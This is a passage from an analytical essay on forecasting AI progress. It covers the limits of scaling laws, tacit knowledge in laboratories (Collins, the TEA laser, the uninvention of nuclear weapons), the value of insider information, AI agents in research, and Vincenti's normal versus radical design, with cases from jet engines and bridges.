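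OpenAI ran into this difficulty when it tried to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It left out the fifteen hardest, because very low success rates are hard to estimate, and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. In another test, Hindsight Neglect, models must judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending that trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

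Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how common such surprises are by checking whether performance on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a simple curve as the loss fell. It did on 18 (39%). On the others, models got worse, improved and then declined, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Small details also mattered. On a test of common sense, one research group's results followed a clean curve, while those of another group, which used a different number of answer choices, rose and fell.

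The 39% figure is the share of tasks that fitted one family of curves in one collection of models, so the other 61% may still be predictable by other methods. Lourie, Hu and Cho suggest that better techniques may overcome some of the difficulties. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts benchmark scores with an average error below 3 percentage points, for runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation as any in the fit, but it leaves out models that score close to chance, which are the hard cases. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) deals with these by giving the models varying amounts of help during the test. Small models that score almost nothing unaided improve smoothly as the help increases. A curve fitted to both model size and the amount of help then predicts how a larger model will do with no help. These forecasts worked for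 models with up to 5,600 times as much computation, whereas a curve fitted to the unaided scores alone predicted too much progress.

Developers can also use loss to predict abilities indirectly. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. This helps a team find a cheaper way to reach a given loss. It helps less in forecasting a record-breaking model, because there is no existing model with the predicted loss to test. The link between loss and abilities also does not hold when developers change the training data. A single loss figure is also an average over many kinds of text, and Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, point out that clean overall trends can hide differences between groups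 within the test data.

### What changes when a rule becomes a law

The rule "lower the learning rate if the loss jumps" leaves its user to decide what counts as a jump and how far to lower the rate, whereas a law that predicts a loss of 2.252 leaves no such choices. The law concerns one quantity, holds over a range of model sizes that someone has to defend, and assumes that the team keeps to a fixed recipe. Within those limits, it is the kind of premise the builder's inference needs, because it is a general proposition that covers a model nobody has trained.

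An error in a law stated this exactly is also much easier to find than one in an experienced engineer's feeling that bigger is better. Lourie, Cho and colleagues recall that in 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with more computation to increase the number of parameters much faster than the amount of data. As a result, several teams trained large models on too little data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Computation is proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so a team with a hundred times as much computation should increase each tenfold. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices such as how long to warm up the learning rate and whether to tune settings separately for each model size.

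Once someone has published the law and the measurements, an outsider can use them too. The journalist could put the amount of computation into OpenAI's formula and get the same forecast as the company's best engineer. Researchers have also begun to write down how to fit such laws. MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* describes guidelines for developers, which include training models of several sizes, using measurements taken during training, and discarding those from the first 10 billion tokens. According to the guidelines, developers can expect an error of about 4% at best, but a forecast with an error of up to 20% can still help them decide. Someone who follows these steps is relying on published evidence, even if it took great skill to gather.

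### Judging when a law applies

A defender of the builder's inference can reply that applying a formula takes skill. Lourie, Cho and colleagues give this reply some support. They fitted laws to models with between 4 million and 34 million parameters, varying how many combinations of settings they tried when tuning each size. The law was invisible with 4 or 16 combinations, visible but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256.

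Small models are harder to tune than large ones. At 4 million parameters, about 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tried four combinations at each size would have a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smallest model and a 73% chance for the largest. The small models would often look worse than they should, which would distort the curve for a reason not visible in the data. An experienced engineer might suspect poor tuning, while a beginner would conclude that no law existed.

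Even with good tuning, the same results can support opposite forecasts. Lourie, Cho and colleagues compared models that apply normalization before each main computation (pre-norm) with models that apply it after (post-norm). When they let c, the loss that no amount of computation removes, differ between the two designs, post-norm appeared to win at sizes beyond those they had tested. When they assumed the same c for both, pre-norm stayed ahead. They preferred pre-norm, partly because it was easier to tune and did better at the sizes where they trusted the law most. They conclude that the small scale "is informative, but requires judgment." The field had already settled on pre-norm, so their choice doesn't independently test their judgment.

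Skill also helps make the forecasts come true. OpenAI notes that such laws apply to properly trained models, and it developed methods that would behave predictably at many scales. The journalist can calculate GPT-4's loss correctly from the formula only because skilled people kept the training run within the conditions the formula assumes.

Skill has a role here, but a narrower one than the builder's inference requires. An engineer may be good at noticing that a small model is badly tuned, or that a new run differs from those used to fit the curve, and still know no better than the journalist what happens where the curve does not apply. Some of her judgment can also be written down. Lourie, Cho and colleagues turn theirs into a list of checks, such as whether larger models are becoming easier to tune and whether the law predicts results at a model size left out of the fit.

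Researchers could test whatever judgment remains. They could show practitioners the results of small models on Lourie, Hu and Cho's 46 tasks and ask on which tasks performance will follow a simple curve as the models grow. Someone who answered "no" every time would be right about 28 of the 46, or 61%, so practitioners would have to beat both that score and outsiders who had the same results and list of checks.

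## Tacit knowledge in AI laboratories: what could be told and what could not

Lourie, Cho and colleagues turned their judgment about small experiments into a list of checks, from which any reader can learn part of their skill. The builder's inference needs premises that a builder can state, so it depends heavily on how much more of their know-how AI laboratories could write down this way.

Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell." We can recognize one face among a million, for example, but usually can't tell anyone how we do it. He called such knowledge tacit. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, points out that the remark leaves open in what sense we can't tell it. Perhaps we can't say everything we know at one time, or perhaps nobody could ever put some of it into words. The journalist needs to know which, because asking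 more questions would help only in the first case.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps people from stating it.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could state but haven't. They may be keeping a secret, explaining may take too long, or they may not realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls it tacit "for no deep reason". *Somatic* tacit knowledge is what we can do but can't describe, because of the way our bodies and brains work. *Collective* tacit knowledge exists in a community's practice, as the rules of a language do, and a person has it only by taking part.

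Cycling requires both somatic and collective knowledge. Polanyi worked out that a cyclist who is leaning over by an angle α at speed v keeps her balance by steering into a curve whose radius r satisfies

r ∝ v² / α

If a cyclist doubles her speed but leans at the same angle, her curve must have four times the radius. Nobody can ride by doing this calculation, but a robot with faster reactions might, so Collins thinks we could in principle make the knowledge of balance explicit. In traffic, a cyclist also has to judge whether a driver who slows down means to let her pass. The answer depends on customs that differ between cities and change over the years. Collins writes that we can only "borrow" collective knowledge, because it belongs to the group (quoted on the blog Knowledge Problem, 2010).

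He believes that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he accepts that some genius might. A learner can't easily tell which kind of knowledge she is missing, because the way to get it is always to spend time with people who have it.

### A laser that nobody built from papers alone

Collins's ideas go back to a study of physicists. In 1971 he located seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated one in 1968 and announced it two years later. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that several people had tried to build one using written sources alone, and nobody he had spoken to had succeeded. The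 laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Four of the twelve transfers of know-how that he mapped involved someone moving temporarily between laboratories. He also records two failed attempts to learn from people who had all the details but had never built a laser.

The articles left out, among other things, the importance of the length of one wire. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that people working from a circuit diagram naturally stood a heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from it to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance (resistance to a sudden change in current) was too high for the laser to work. People who had visited another laboratory had seen the capacitor in a metal frame close to the electrode, and they built the same frame.

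Some of the silence was deliberate. One scientist told Collins that he had always told the truth but "not the whole truth". Other scientists didn't talk to each other. One British laboratory lost perhaps six months and £2,000 trying and failing to machine electrodes to a precise mathematical curve. Another had filed the shape roughly by hand from a template, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

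Collins later judged that much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was relational, meaning that it could have been put into words. The examples support this, since the advice about the wire and the banister rail fits into two sentences. He also avoided claiming that it was impossible to build the laser from papers, because somebody might reinvent it without reading any.

Thornton objects that in the early days nobody knew the wire's length mattered. Scientists who copied a working laser copied its short wire too, so their success didn't depend on knowing the length, even tacitly. This is a good objection, and it also weakens the builder's inference, because a laboratory can have and even pass on something that makes its methods work without anyone there knowing what it is. Asking the builders would not have helped, since one of them told Collins that he had four theories of how the more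 advanced version worked, "which contradict each other".

### Copying the atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, extend the argument to a much larger technology, nuclear weapons. They argue that if all the designers retired without training successors, the bomb would in an important sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted one would partly have to invent it again.

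The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarised the historical evidence. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet scientists set out to copy it with Stalin's full support, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

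It is hard to say how much of the delay came from missing know-how. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. The British case counts against the simplest version of their view, that knowledge moves with the people who have it. Perhaps each returning scientist had learned only part of the work, or perhaps industry was the bottleneck in Britain too.

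An American experiment gave a different result. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory picked three young physicists for their ignorance of nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but they built nothing, and experienced designers worked out the result of any test they described in writing. The physicists were learning from experts one question at a time, which is how people usually make relational knowledge explicit.

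The weapons study can't show whether the missing knowledge could have been formulated. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has formulated and "perhaps" nobody can. Collins later distinguished knowledge that hasn't been formulated from knowledge that can't be.

### Sorting what a laboratory knows

Even people who know Collins's scheme well can disagree about how to classify a case. For example, laboratories pass on craft knowledge by exchanging staff. Collins classes much of this knowledge as relational, but Taber, in a review of the book, treats it as collective. It is safer to ask what would happen if someone tried to write the knowledge down.

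| What people at a laboratory know | Why outsiders don't know it | Likely kind | A way to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mixture of training data | The company keeps it secret | Relational | Publish it and see whether another team gets similar results |
| Which experiments failed | Nobody took the time to write them up | Relational | Publish the records and see whether others avoid the same mistakes |
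| That a loss curve is about to go wrong | The engineer can't say what she sees in it | Perhaps somatic | Train a program on old curves and compare its forecasts with hers |
| Which results to trust, and when a model is good enough | The standards develop in conversation | Partly collective | Give a newcomer the written criteria and compare her verdicts with the group's |

The relational group seems to be large. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026) that even companies that release their models keep some things secret, such as their data mixtures. Very little is public about how the leading companies train a model's character. Laboratories may also misjudge what others know. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI had a secret method of training models to reason and wrongly assumed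 its competitors already knew about it.

Hardly anything in model training is somatic in the way that balance is, since the work is mostly reading screens and typing. But Collins's somatic category covers brains as well as bodies, and an engineer may recognise a failing run much as we recognise a face. To test this, a researcher could cut off each of 200 old loss curves an hour before the outcome, train a program on half of them, and compare its predictions with the engineer's on the rest. If the program did as well as the engineer, the curves would contain signs of trouble that someone could look for and describe. Wortsman and colleagues found such a sign for one kind of failure when they used rising attention scores to predict that a larger model would diverge.

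Thornton would warn against concluding that the engineer had known the program's rule all along. Collins counts a task as less tacit once a machine can do it, but we can't learn how a human typist knows where the keys are from a machine that types from a printed page. Replying to two earlier reviews, Collins admitted that something in how he separated knowledge from human experience was "not quite squared-away". For forecasting, it matters only whether somebody has the rule. If the rule came from the program, the journalist has it because of the researcher who built the test, and the engineer's skill showed only that it was worth looking for.

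Collins's best example of collective tacit knowledge is a master baker's judgment of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but this judgment takes someone who belongs to the society that will eat the bread. People who train an AI model must similarly judge whether a run is good enough to continue. Outside experts disagreed about Marin's loss spikes, so the team had no agreed standard to follow.

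Scientists also have to decide whose results to believe. Collins (2001) studied Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat them, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge, and personal contact helped scientists decide whether to trust one another. But Collins also suggested that adding a little information to experimental reports would make results easier to repeat, so some of the missing knowledge was relational, meaning that it could have been told.

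A team can also know how to do something that none of its members could do alone. One person understands the data, another the software that splits the model across processors, and a third the settings. Interconnects advises laboratories to avoid information silos, but concedes that they are in many ways inevitable when the best employees hold so much of the know-how. This group know-how need not be collective in Collins's sense, because each member might be able to explain her part, but a journalist would have to interview all of them to hear about the whole.

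### People who move and companies that catch up

If a laboratory's advantage lay in habits that only its own staff shared, people who left could not take it with them, and new companies would need many years to catch up.

Researchers often move between AI laboratories. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that, within a month, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder in a year to leave the start-up Thinking Machines. Axios describes the leading laboratories as a single, tightly connected ecosystem, so their staff may share much of the same collective knowledge. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. If the allegation is true, that information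 was relational, because a candidate could reveal it in an interview.

New companies have also caught up quickly. xAI and DeepSeek both started in 2023. By March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), xAI's best model was rated 1,495 and DeepSeek's 1,424 in a public contest where people vote for the better of two answers, while the leader, Anthropic's, was rated 1,503. On the scale used in chess, a model with a lead of d points should win a share of

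1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of its contests. The leading model should therefore beat xAI's about 51% of the time and DeepSeek's about 61%. A month later, Meta's new laboratory released its first leading model, Muse Spark, which R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* reports in fourth place on another index. Meta had spent heavily to hire researchers from elsewhere, though several soon left.

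These companies could acquire whatever know-how they needed within a few years. We can't tell how much of it came with new staff, because the companies also had money, computers and published papers. Shlegeris adds that the makers of openly released models probably trained them partly on answers from other companies' models, so the makers' methods may be further behind than their models' scores suggest.

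Interconnects describes a case in which written instructions seem to help a great deal. More than 20 people worked on Tülu 3, a post-training recipe that its developers published in detail. One of them estimates that two to four focused engineers could now apply the same approach, and that extending the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. This is an estimate rather than the result of a trial, but it suggests that the recipe is much more useful to engineers than the laser papers were to the physicists who failed using them.

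The difference arises partly because a released program contains every setting, including those whose importance its authors never noticed, while a circuit diagram doesn't give the length of a wire. Another team can run the program without understanding it any better than its authors did, just as the laser builders could copy the metal frame. Easy copying is therefore a sign that a method is portable, but it is weak evidence of how well anyone understands it.

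### AI agents as a test

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, allow a more direct test. They have no bodies and have never apprenticed in a laboratory, so any engineering they can do requires neither human hands nor years of membership in the community.

They can do a lot. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company describes a benchmark on which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people reviewing the code have now become the bottleneck at the company. Suppose that writing code used to take half of a team's time and agents make it ten times faster. The team as a whole then works only

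1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

times as fast, and even instant coding could not take it beyond 2. The half that remains includes deciding what to try and whether to believe the result.

These figures suggest that much engineering know-how was relational, since agents could pick it up from text and code that people had already written. But developers also train agents by setting them tasks and rewarding success, so an agent may have learned part of its skill by practice. That part would be stored in its parameters in a form that nobody has put into words, and would be as tacit as it was in the engineer. The journalist could then hire the agent to rescue a training run and still learn nothing from it about later models.

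Companies' figures about themselves also call for caution. gentic.news, summarising Anthropic's post, mentions a poll in which the median member of Anthropic's research staff estimated a roughly fourfold gain in output from the company's latest model. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and judged that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. That difficulty could also affect the newer poll.

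Agents have done much worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two good unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results and rejected both.

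Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge an approach harshly because it differs from their own. The failure also doesn't show that the agents lacked collective knowledge. Kirgis and colleagues could find out more by repeating the test and giving the agents the original team's messages and recorded meetings. If the agents then made progress, the knowledge they had lacked was relational.

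Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, would expect such gaps to last wherever knowledge is new. They draw on a study of physicists who ignored a fringe paper on gravitational waves, largely because of tacit knowledge built up in conversation within a closed group. Language models learn from written texts, so Collins and Thorne argue that models "cannot or do not currently" take part in the talk in which scientific knowledge first forms. They apply the same idea to an altered version of a famous puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors. ChatGPT failed on it in 2023 and later models succeeded. Collins and Thorne attribute this to what people had written in the meantime, or to corrections by hand, rather than to better reasoning.

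This explanation is hard to refute, because whenever a model fails, one can say that people haven't written enough about the problem yet, and whenever it succeeds, that they have. Collins and Thorne made up a new version of the puzzle, on which models and people gave starkly different answers, but they expect models to match people on it soon. A fairer test would use new problems each time, so that no one could have written about them. Collins and Thorne's words "do not currently" also leave room for change. Laboratories can record and transcribe conversations, and agents that write most of a company's code can already read much of what its staff write to each other.

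Anthropic has some evidence that AI models can acquire research judgment. According to gentic.news's report of an Anthropic post, the best model's choice of the next step in a research session beat the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step in a project that someone else has set up is easier than choosing the project. But if the trend continues, it will be hard to argue that this part of research judgment exists only among people who talk to each other.

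### What untold knowledge is worth to a forecaster

A company could publish its relational knowledge, such as a secret scaling law or a list of failed experiments, and outsiders could then check it. Until it does, outsiders have to take an insider's word for it, though an independent auditor with access could do much of the checking.

Collective knowledge is of limited help to a forecaster. A fluent speaker of English knows whether a sentence sounds right, but she can't tell from her fluency how people will speak in thirty years, since that depends on what millions of others do. Similarly, a researcher may be an excellent judge of which results her colleagues will trust this year, but if the field adopts new methods, its standards will change and she will have to learn them again along with everyone else. No single expert has all of this knowledge, so a panel drawn from several laboratories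 would be a better source than one distinguished engineer.

Shlegeris has tried to quantify the value of inside information. He imagines choosing between a job at a leading AI company, with access to its private information, and a crystal ball that tells him everything he would otherwise know n months from now. He thinks he would be indifferent if n were about 2.5. The company employees he has asked gave a similar median answer, though he would like someone to do a proper survey.

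Shlegeris's estimate covers only information that helps make AI go well, not other advantages of the job, such as using the newest models. He also talks to company researchers all the time, so someone who only reads the news would gain more from working at a company. He thinks that insiders' most valuable knowledge is about how companies train models to behave safely. He ranks early knowledge of what models can do second, and this advantage has shrunk as companies release models faster. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the model o1 secret for about ten months. He ranks secrets about algorithms last. The success of ChatGPT surprised even insiders, including people who had worked on it.

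If he is right, an employee's forecast for the next five years should, as far as information goes, be about as good as one a well-connected outsider could make ten or eleven weeks later. That advantage is small over five years, but over the next three months it might cover nearly everything the forecaster wants to know. Inside access should therefore help most in forecasting the next training run and least in forecasting new kinds of systems. Shlegeris warns that his estimate may not hold. A company that pulled far ahead could keep its models to itself for longer, and two months of information would be worth more if AI were progressing faster.

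One commenter on the post writes that people inside a laboratory may work on an idea for years before anyone knows whether it will succeed, and that many trade secrets do stay secret. He finds this hard to reconcile, however, with the small gap between open and closed models. Such ideas could make the estimate too low for longer forecasts, since an outsider who could see 2.5 months ahead would still not hear about them. But many of them will fail, and the insiders don't know which. Another commenter points out that employees who are sure their company has the secret of some ability may ignore outside research on it, so inside access can also make a forecaster worse.

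One could also reply that reading all of a laboratory's information teaches a person less than running experiments there. If so, the advantage comes from skill rather than access, and the 2.5 months don't include it. A company could measure it by asking employees who train models and employees who only read the internal reports for forecasts about its next model, then comparing how often each group was right.

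## Normal and radical design: when engineering knowledge carries over

An AI laboratory's staff gained their knowledge from models of a particular design, whether they have written it down or keep it in their heads. Historians have used the longer records of older branches of engineering to find out how well engineers' knowledge still applied after they had extended a design or replaced it.

### How a device works and what its designer assumes

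Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge* (1958) used the term *operational principle* for the way a device's parts work together to achieve its purpose. Jackson's *Engineering and Software Engineering* illustrates this with a pendulum clock. A weight turns a drum, and gears pass the force to the hands and a toothed wheel. Each swing of the pendulum lets this wheel turn by one tooth. The swings take almost equal times, so the hands measure time.

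Polanyi thought that a complete physical and chemical description of a clock would not reveal that the object was a clock, because the description would leave out its purpose. Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes him on how an operational principle differs from a law of nature: "It is an action, which as such can succeed or fail." Bunge distinguished rules from laws in much the same way.

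A clock also depends on its surroundings, and Jackson notes that it would not work under water or on a ship at sea. The laws of nature reach further. A pendulum of length l takes

T = 2π√(l/g)

for each full swing, so on the moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, a swing would take about 2.5 times as long. Jackson considers such a prediction pointless, because nobody intends the clock for the moon. But a forecaster often has to answer questions of this kind. A clockmaker who had built a thousand clocks might not know the answer, while a student with the formula could work it out in a minute.

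Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, built on Polanyi's idea in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). In what he calls *normal design*, the engineer knows from the start how the device works and what its *normal configuration* is, meaning the arrangement of parts that designers usually adopt. She has good reason to expect success if she keeps to these. In *radical design*, she largely does not know how to arrange the device, or even how it will work, and she hopes only for something good enough to be worth developing further.

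Normal design can still be difficult and creative. Before the jet engine, a designer of aircraft engines assumed that the engine would have pistons, with the cylinders in a circle if they were air-cooled and in straight rows if they were liquid-cooled. Within those limits, he worked hard to make the engine lighter, more powerful or more economical.

### Which knowledge survives a change of principle

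Vincenti divided what design engineers know into six categories. He studied only normal design, so he did not work out which categories would still apply after a change of principle. The last column below applies his categories to the change from piston engines to turbojets, which burn fuel in compressed air and push the aircraft forward with a jet of hot gas.

| Category | Example from piston engines | Value to a designer of turbojets |
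|---|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts | Pistons turn a shaft, which turns a propeller | Little |
| Criteria and specifications | Limits on weight and fuel consumption | High, though thrust replaces shaft power |
| Theoretical tools | Thermodynamics, and theories of burning in a cylinder | High for the general theory, low for the rest |
| Quantitative data | The strength of metals when hot | Some, but turbine blades need new measurements |
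| Practical considerations | What usually goes wrong with valves | Little |
| Design instrumentalities | Ways of dividing up a problem and judging a test | High |

General theory and working methods carry over best to a radical design. But specialists share much of this knowledge with other engineers. Their knowledge of a particular device is mostly what sets them apart, and it loses most of its value.

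Stacey and colleagues argue that Vincenti's list has no proper place for methods, meaning explicit procedures for carrying out a task. Many methods should still work when the principle behind a design changes, since engineers can use the same procedure to look for weak points in a piston engine or a turbojet. They are less useful to a forecaster, because engineers can't use a test procedure to find out what a new engine does until there is an engine to test.

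Pitt (2001) is more optimistic. In *What Engineers Know*, he argues that engineering knowledge carries over better than scientific knowledge, because scientists replace their theories, whereas anyone can use a handbook of stress calculations anywhere, "as long as you factor in the appropriate contingencies." He is right about the handbook, which jet engine designers could keep using. But somebody has to know which contingencies matter, and with a new device, often nobody knows this yet.

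### Who foresaw the jet engine

Edward Constant told the history of the turbojet in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980). Around 1930, piston engines were improving quickly, and specialists had no failure to explain. They knew how to force more air into the cylinders, cool them better and use better fuels. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, a British seaplane set a speed record of 407 miles per hour in 1931, and an Italian aircraft raised it to 440 in 1934. Engineers had known the principle of the jet engine since early in the century, but jet engines work well only at several hundred miles per hour, so most designers had no use for them.

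Constant introduced the term *presumptive anomaly* for cases where scientific assumptions imply that the usual kind of device will fail or work badly under future conditions, or that a different kind would do much better. The anomaly is presumptive because the device has not failed yet.

One such problem concerned the propeller. The tips of its blades move forwards with the aircraft and also round in a circle. If V is the aircraft's speed, D the propeller's diameter and n the number of turns per second, the speed of the tips is

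√(V² + (πnD)²)

Suppose a propeller 3 metres across turns 25 times a second. When the aircraft flies at 100 metres per second (360 km/h), the propeller's tips move at about 256 metres per second. When it flies at 200 metres per second, they move at about 309, faster than sound travels at an altitude of 10 kilometres. As the tips approach the speed of sound, shock waves form and the propeller wastes more and more of the engine's power. Someone who knew only how to build stronger engines would have seen no sign of this limit in their work.

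Aerodynamic theory also implied that streamlined aircraft could fly much faster than those of the 1920s, especially high up, where the air is thin. In 1926 the British researcher A. A. Griffith argued that turbines and compressors would be far more efficient if engineers shaped their blades like wings. In 1928 Frank Whittle, a young air force officer, wrote a thesis on fast flight at high altitude, and in 1930 he applied for a patent on a turbojet. In Germany, Hans von Ohain, who had trained as a physicist, worked with the aircraft builder Ernst Heinkel on the first jet plane, which flew in August 1939. Neither Whittle nor von Ohain had made a career of designing piston engines.

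Earlier that year, a piston-engined Messerschmitt had reached 469 miles per hour. No other piston-engined aircraft beat this record for thirty years, although jets had also removed much of the reason to try.

*The Nature of Technological Knowledge* cites a finding that science contributes very little to what engineers know. That may be true of normal design, but Whittle and von Ohain needed science to conceive of a radical design.

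Scientific training did not guarantee foresight, however. In 1923 the American physicist Edgar Buckingham calculated that a jet would need about four times as much fuel as a propeller at 250 miles per hour, a speed at which jets really are inefficient. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines too heavy for aircraft, although von Ohain's had already flown in secret. Historians tend to write about the theorists whose machines worked, so we don't know how many others saw an anomaly that was not there.

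Practical skill did matter for building the jet engine. British Thomson-Houston, a maker of steam turbines, built Whittle's first engine, and Rolls-Royce, a famous maker of piston engines, became a leading maker of jet engines. People can therefore be very good at developing a new kind of device that they did not foresee.

Knowledge from an old regime can even correct a theory about a new one. In 1946 Allen Puckett calculated that a triangular wing would have much less drag above the speed of sound if its thickest part were well forward. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti (2001) recalls how his team tested this in a wind tunnel at about one and a half times the speed of sound. A wing with its thickest part 20% of the way back had more drag than one with its thickest part halfway back.

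Puckett's theory had left out friction. The team spent about a month adapting a British low-speed technique, then coated the wings with a liquid that dries more slowly where air flows smoothly. The air flowed smoothly over about three quarters of the wing with the ridge halfway back, but over only a quarter of the other wing. Engineers knew from years of experience at lower speeds that air tends to flow smoothly where its pressure falls towards the rear of a wing and to become turbulent where the pressure rises. This rule explained the result, but the team applied it only after the measurement had surprised them.

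### How bridges outgrew a proven design

Engineers can also leave their familiar regime while keeping the same operational principle. Suppose a bridge builder scales up every dimension of a successful design by the same factor. Traffic of the same density puts about the same stress on the steel at every size. But the bridge's weight grows with the cube of its length, while the area of steel carrying it grows only with the square, so the stress from its own weight grows in proportion to its length. The following invented figures show the shares of the steel's strength in use.

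| Length | Used by traffic | Used by the bridge's own weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 50% | 5% | 55% |
| 100 m | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 200 m | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 240 m | 50% | 60% | 110% |

A builder who ignored a bridge's own weight but made every bridge twice as strong as traffic required would succeed until she built one longer than 200 metres. Each success would make her more confident in her method, even though it came closer to failing as her bridges got longer.

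Real bridge designers allow for weight, but they have neglected other effects. In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker compared the bridge disasters at the Dee (1847), the Tay (1879), Quebec (1907) and Tacoma Narrows (1940). They found that designers had extended a type of bridge until an effect that had hardly mattered in the early examples became decisive.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart in a wind of about 40 miles per hour, four months after it opened. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, was a leading authority on suspension bridges, but, as Jackson explains, he had given too little thought to how wind would affect a narrow, shallow roadway. The bridge's main span was 72 times its width, compared with 47 times for the Golden Gate Bridge. Judged by length alone, the bridge would have seemed to be within the familiar range, because its main span was 853 metres and the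 Golden Gate's was 1,280 metres. Marin's team made a similar mistake when it relied on its planned model being between two stable ones in size.

The historian of engineering Henry Petroski pointed out that wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and that John Roebling had stiffened his own bridges to resist it. Moisseiff's generation would have learned more about this danger from those old accidents than from their own recent successes.

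Petroski also noticed that the disasters came about thirty years apart. Several steel box-girder bridges collapsed around 1970, and he suggested that another type might fail around 2000, because each generation of engineers inherits a method without the doubts of the people who invented it. In June 2000 the new Millennium footbridge in London swayed so much when people first walked across it that its owners closed it. Even with this match, Petroski's series is weak evidence for a thirty-year cycle, because it leaves out many other failures. There is much better evidence that success can hide a growing effect, because engineers could identify the neglected effect at Tacoma Narrows and test later bridges for it in wind tunnels.

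### Four advances in AI

The same distinctions can be applied to recent advances in AI, and to one that is only partly here.

| Advance | What stayed the same | What changed | How far earlier know-how carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pre-training | The type of network and the task of predicting text | The amounts of computation and data, and the number of parameters | Mostly, with some surprises |
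| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | The network and its pre-training | Trainers reward correct answers | Well for running the training, less well for choosing the method |
| Long-running agents | The network and many training methods | The model acts, and its actions affect what it has to deal with next | Less well for judging behaviour |
| AI systems that do AI research | Possibly the network and its training | Models do part of the designers' work | Still unclear |

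Scaling up pre-training is the clearest case of normal design. Developers have kept the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and improved its parts. But loss spikes, and learning rates that stopped working when models got larger, show that normal design can go beyond the conditions in which its methods are known to work, as it did in bridge building.

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, trainers let a model make many attempts at a problem and reward those that reach a correct answer. According to its report on the R1 models (2025), DeepSeek trained the pre-trained version of V3 this way, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the share the model solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

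DeepSeek could reuse its network and much of its skill at running large jobs. Other know-how carried over badly. Searching through a tree of possible moves had been central to programs that play Go, but DeepSeek's team could not make a similar search work for text, which has far more possible continuations. A law that predicts the pre-training loss is also little help in predicting the results of this stage, because the trainers are now improving a different number.

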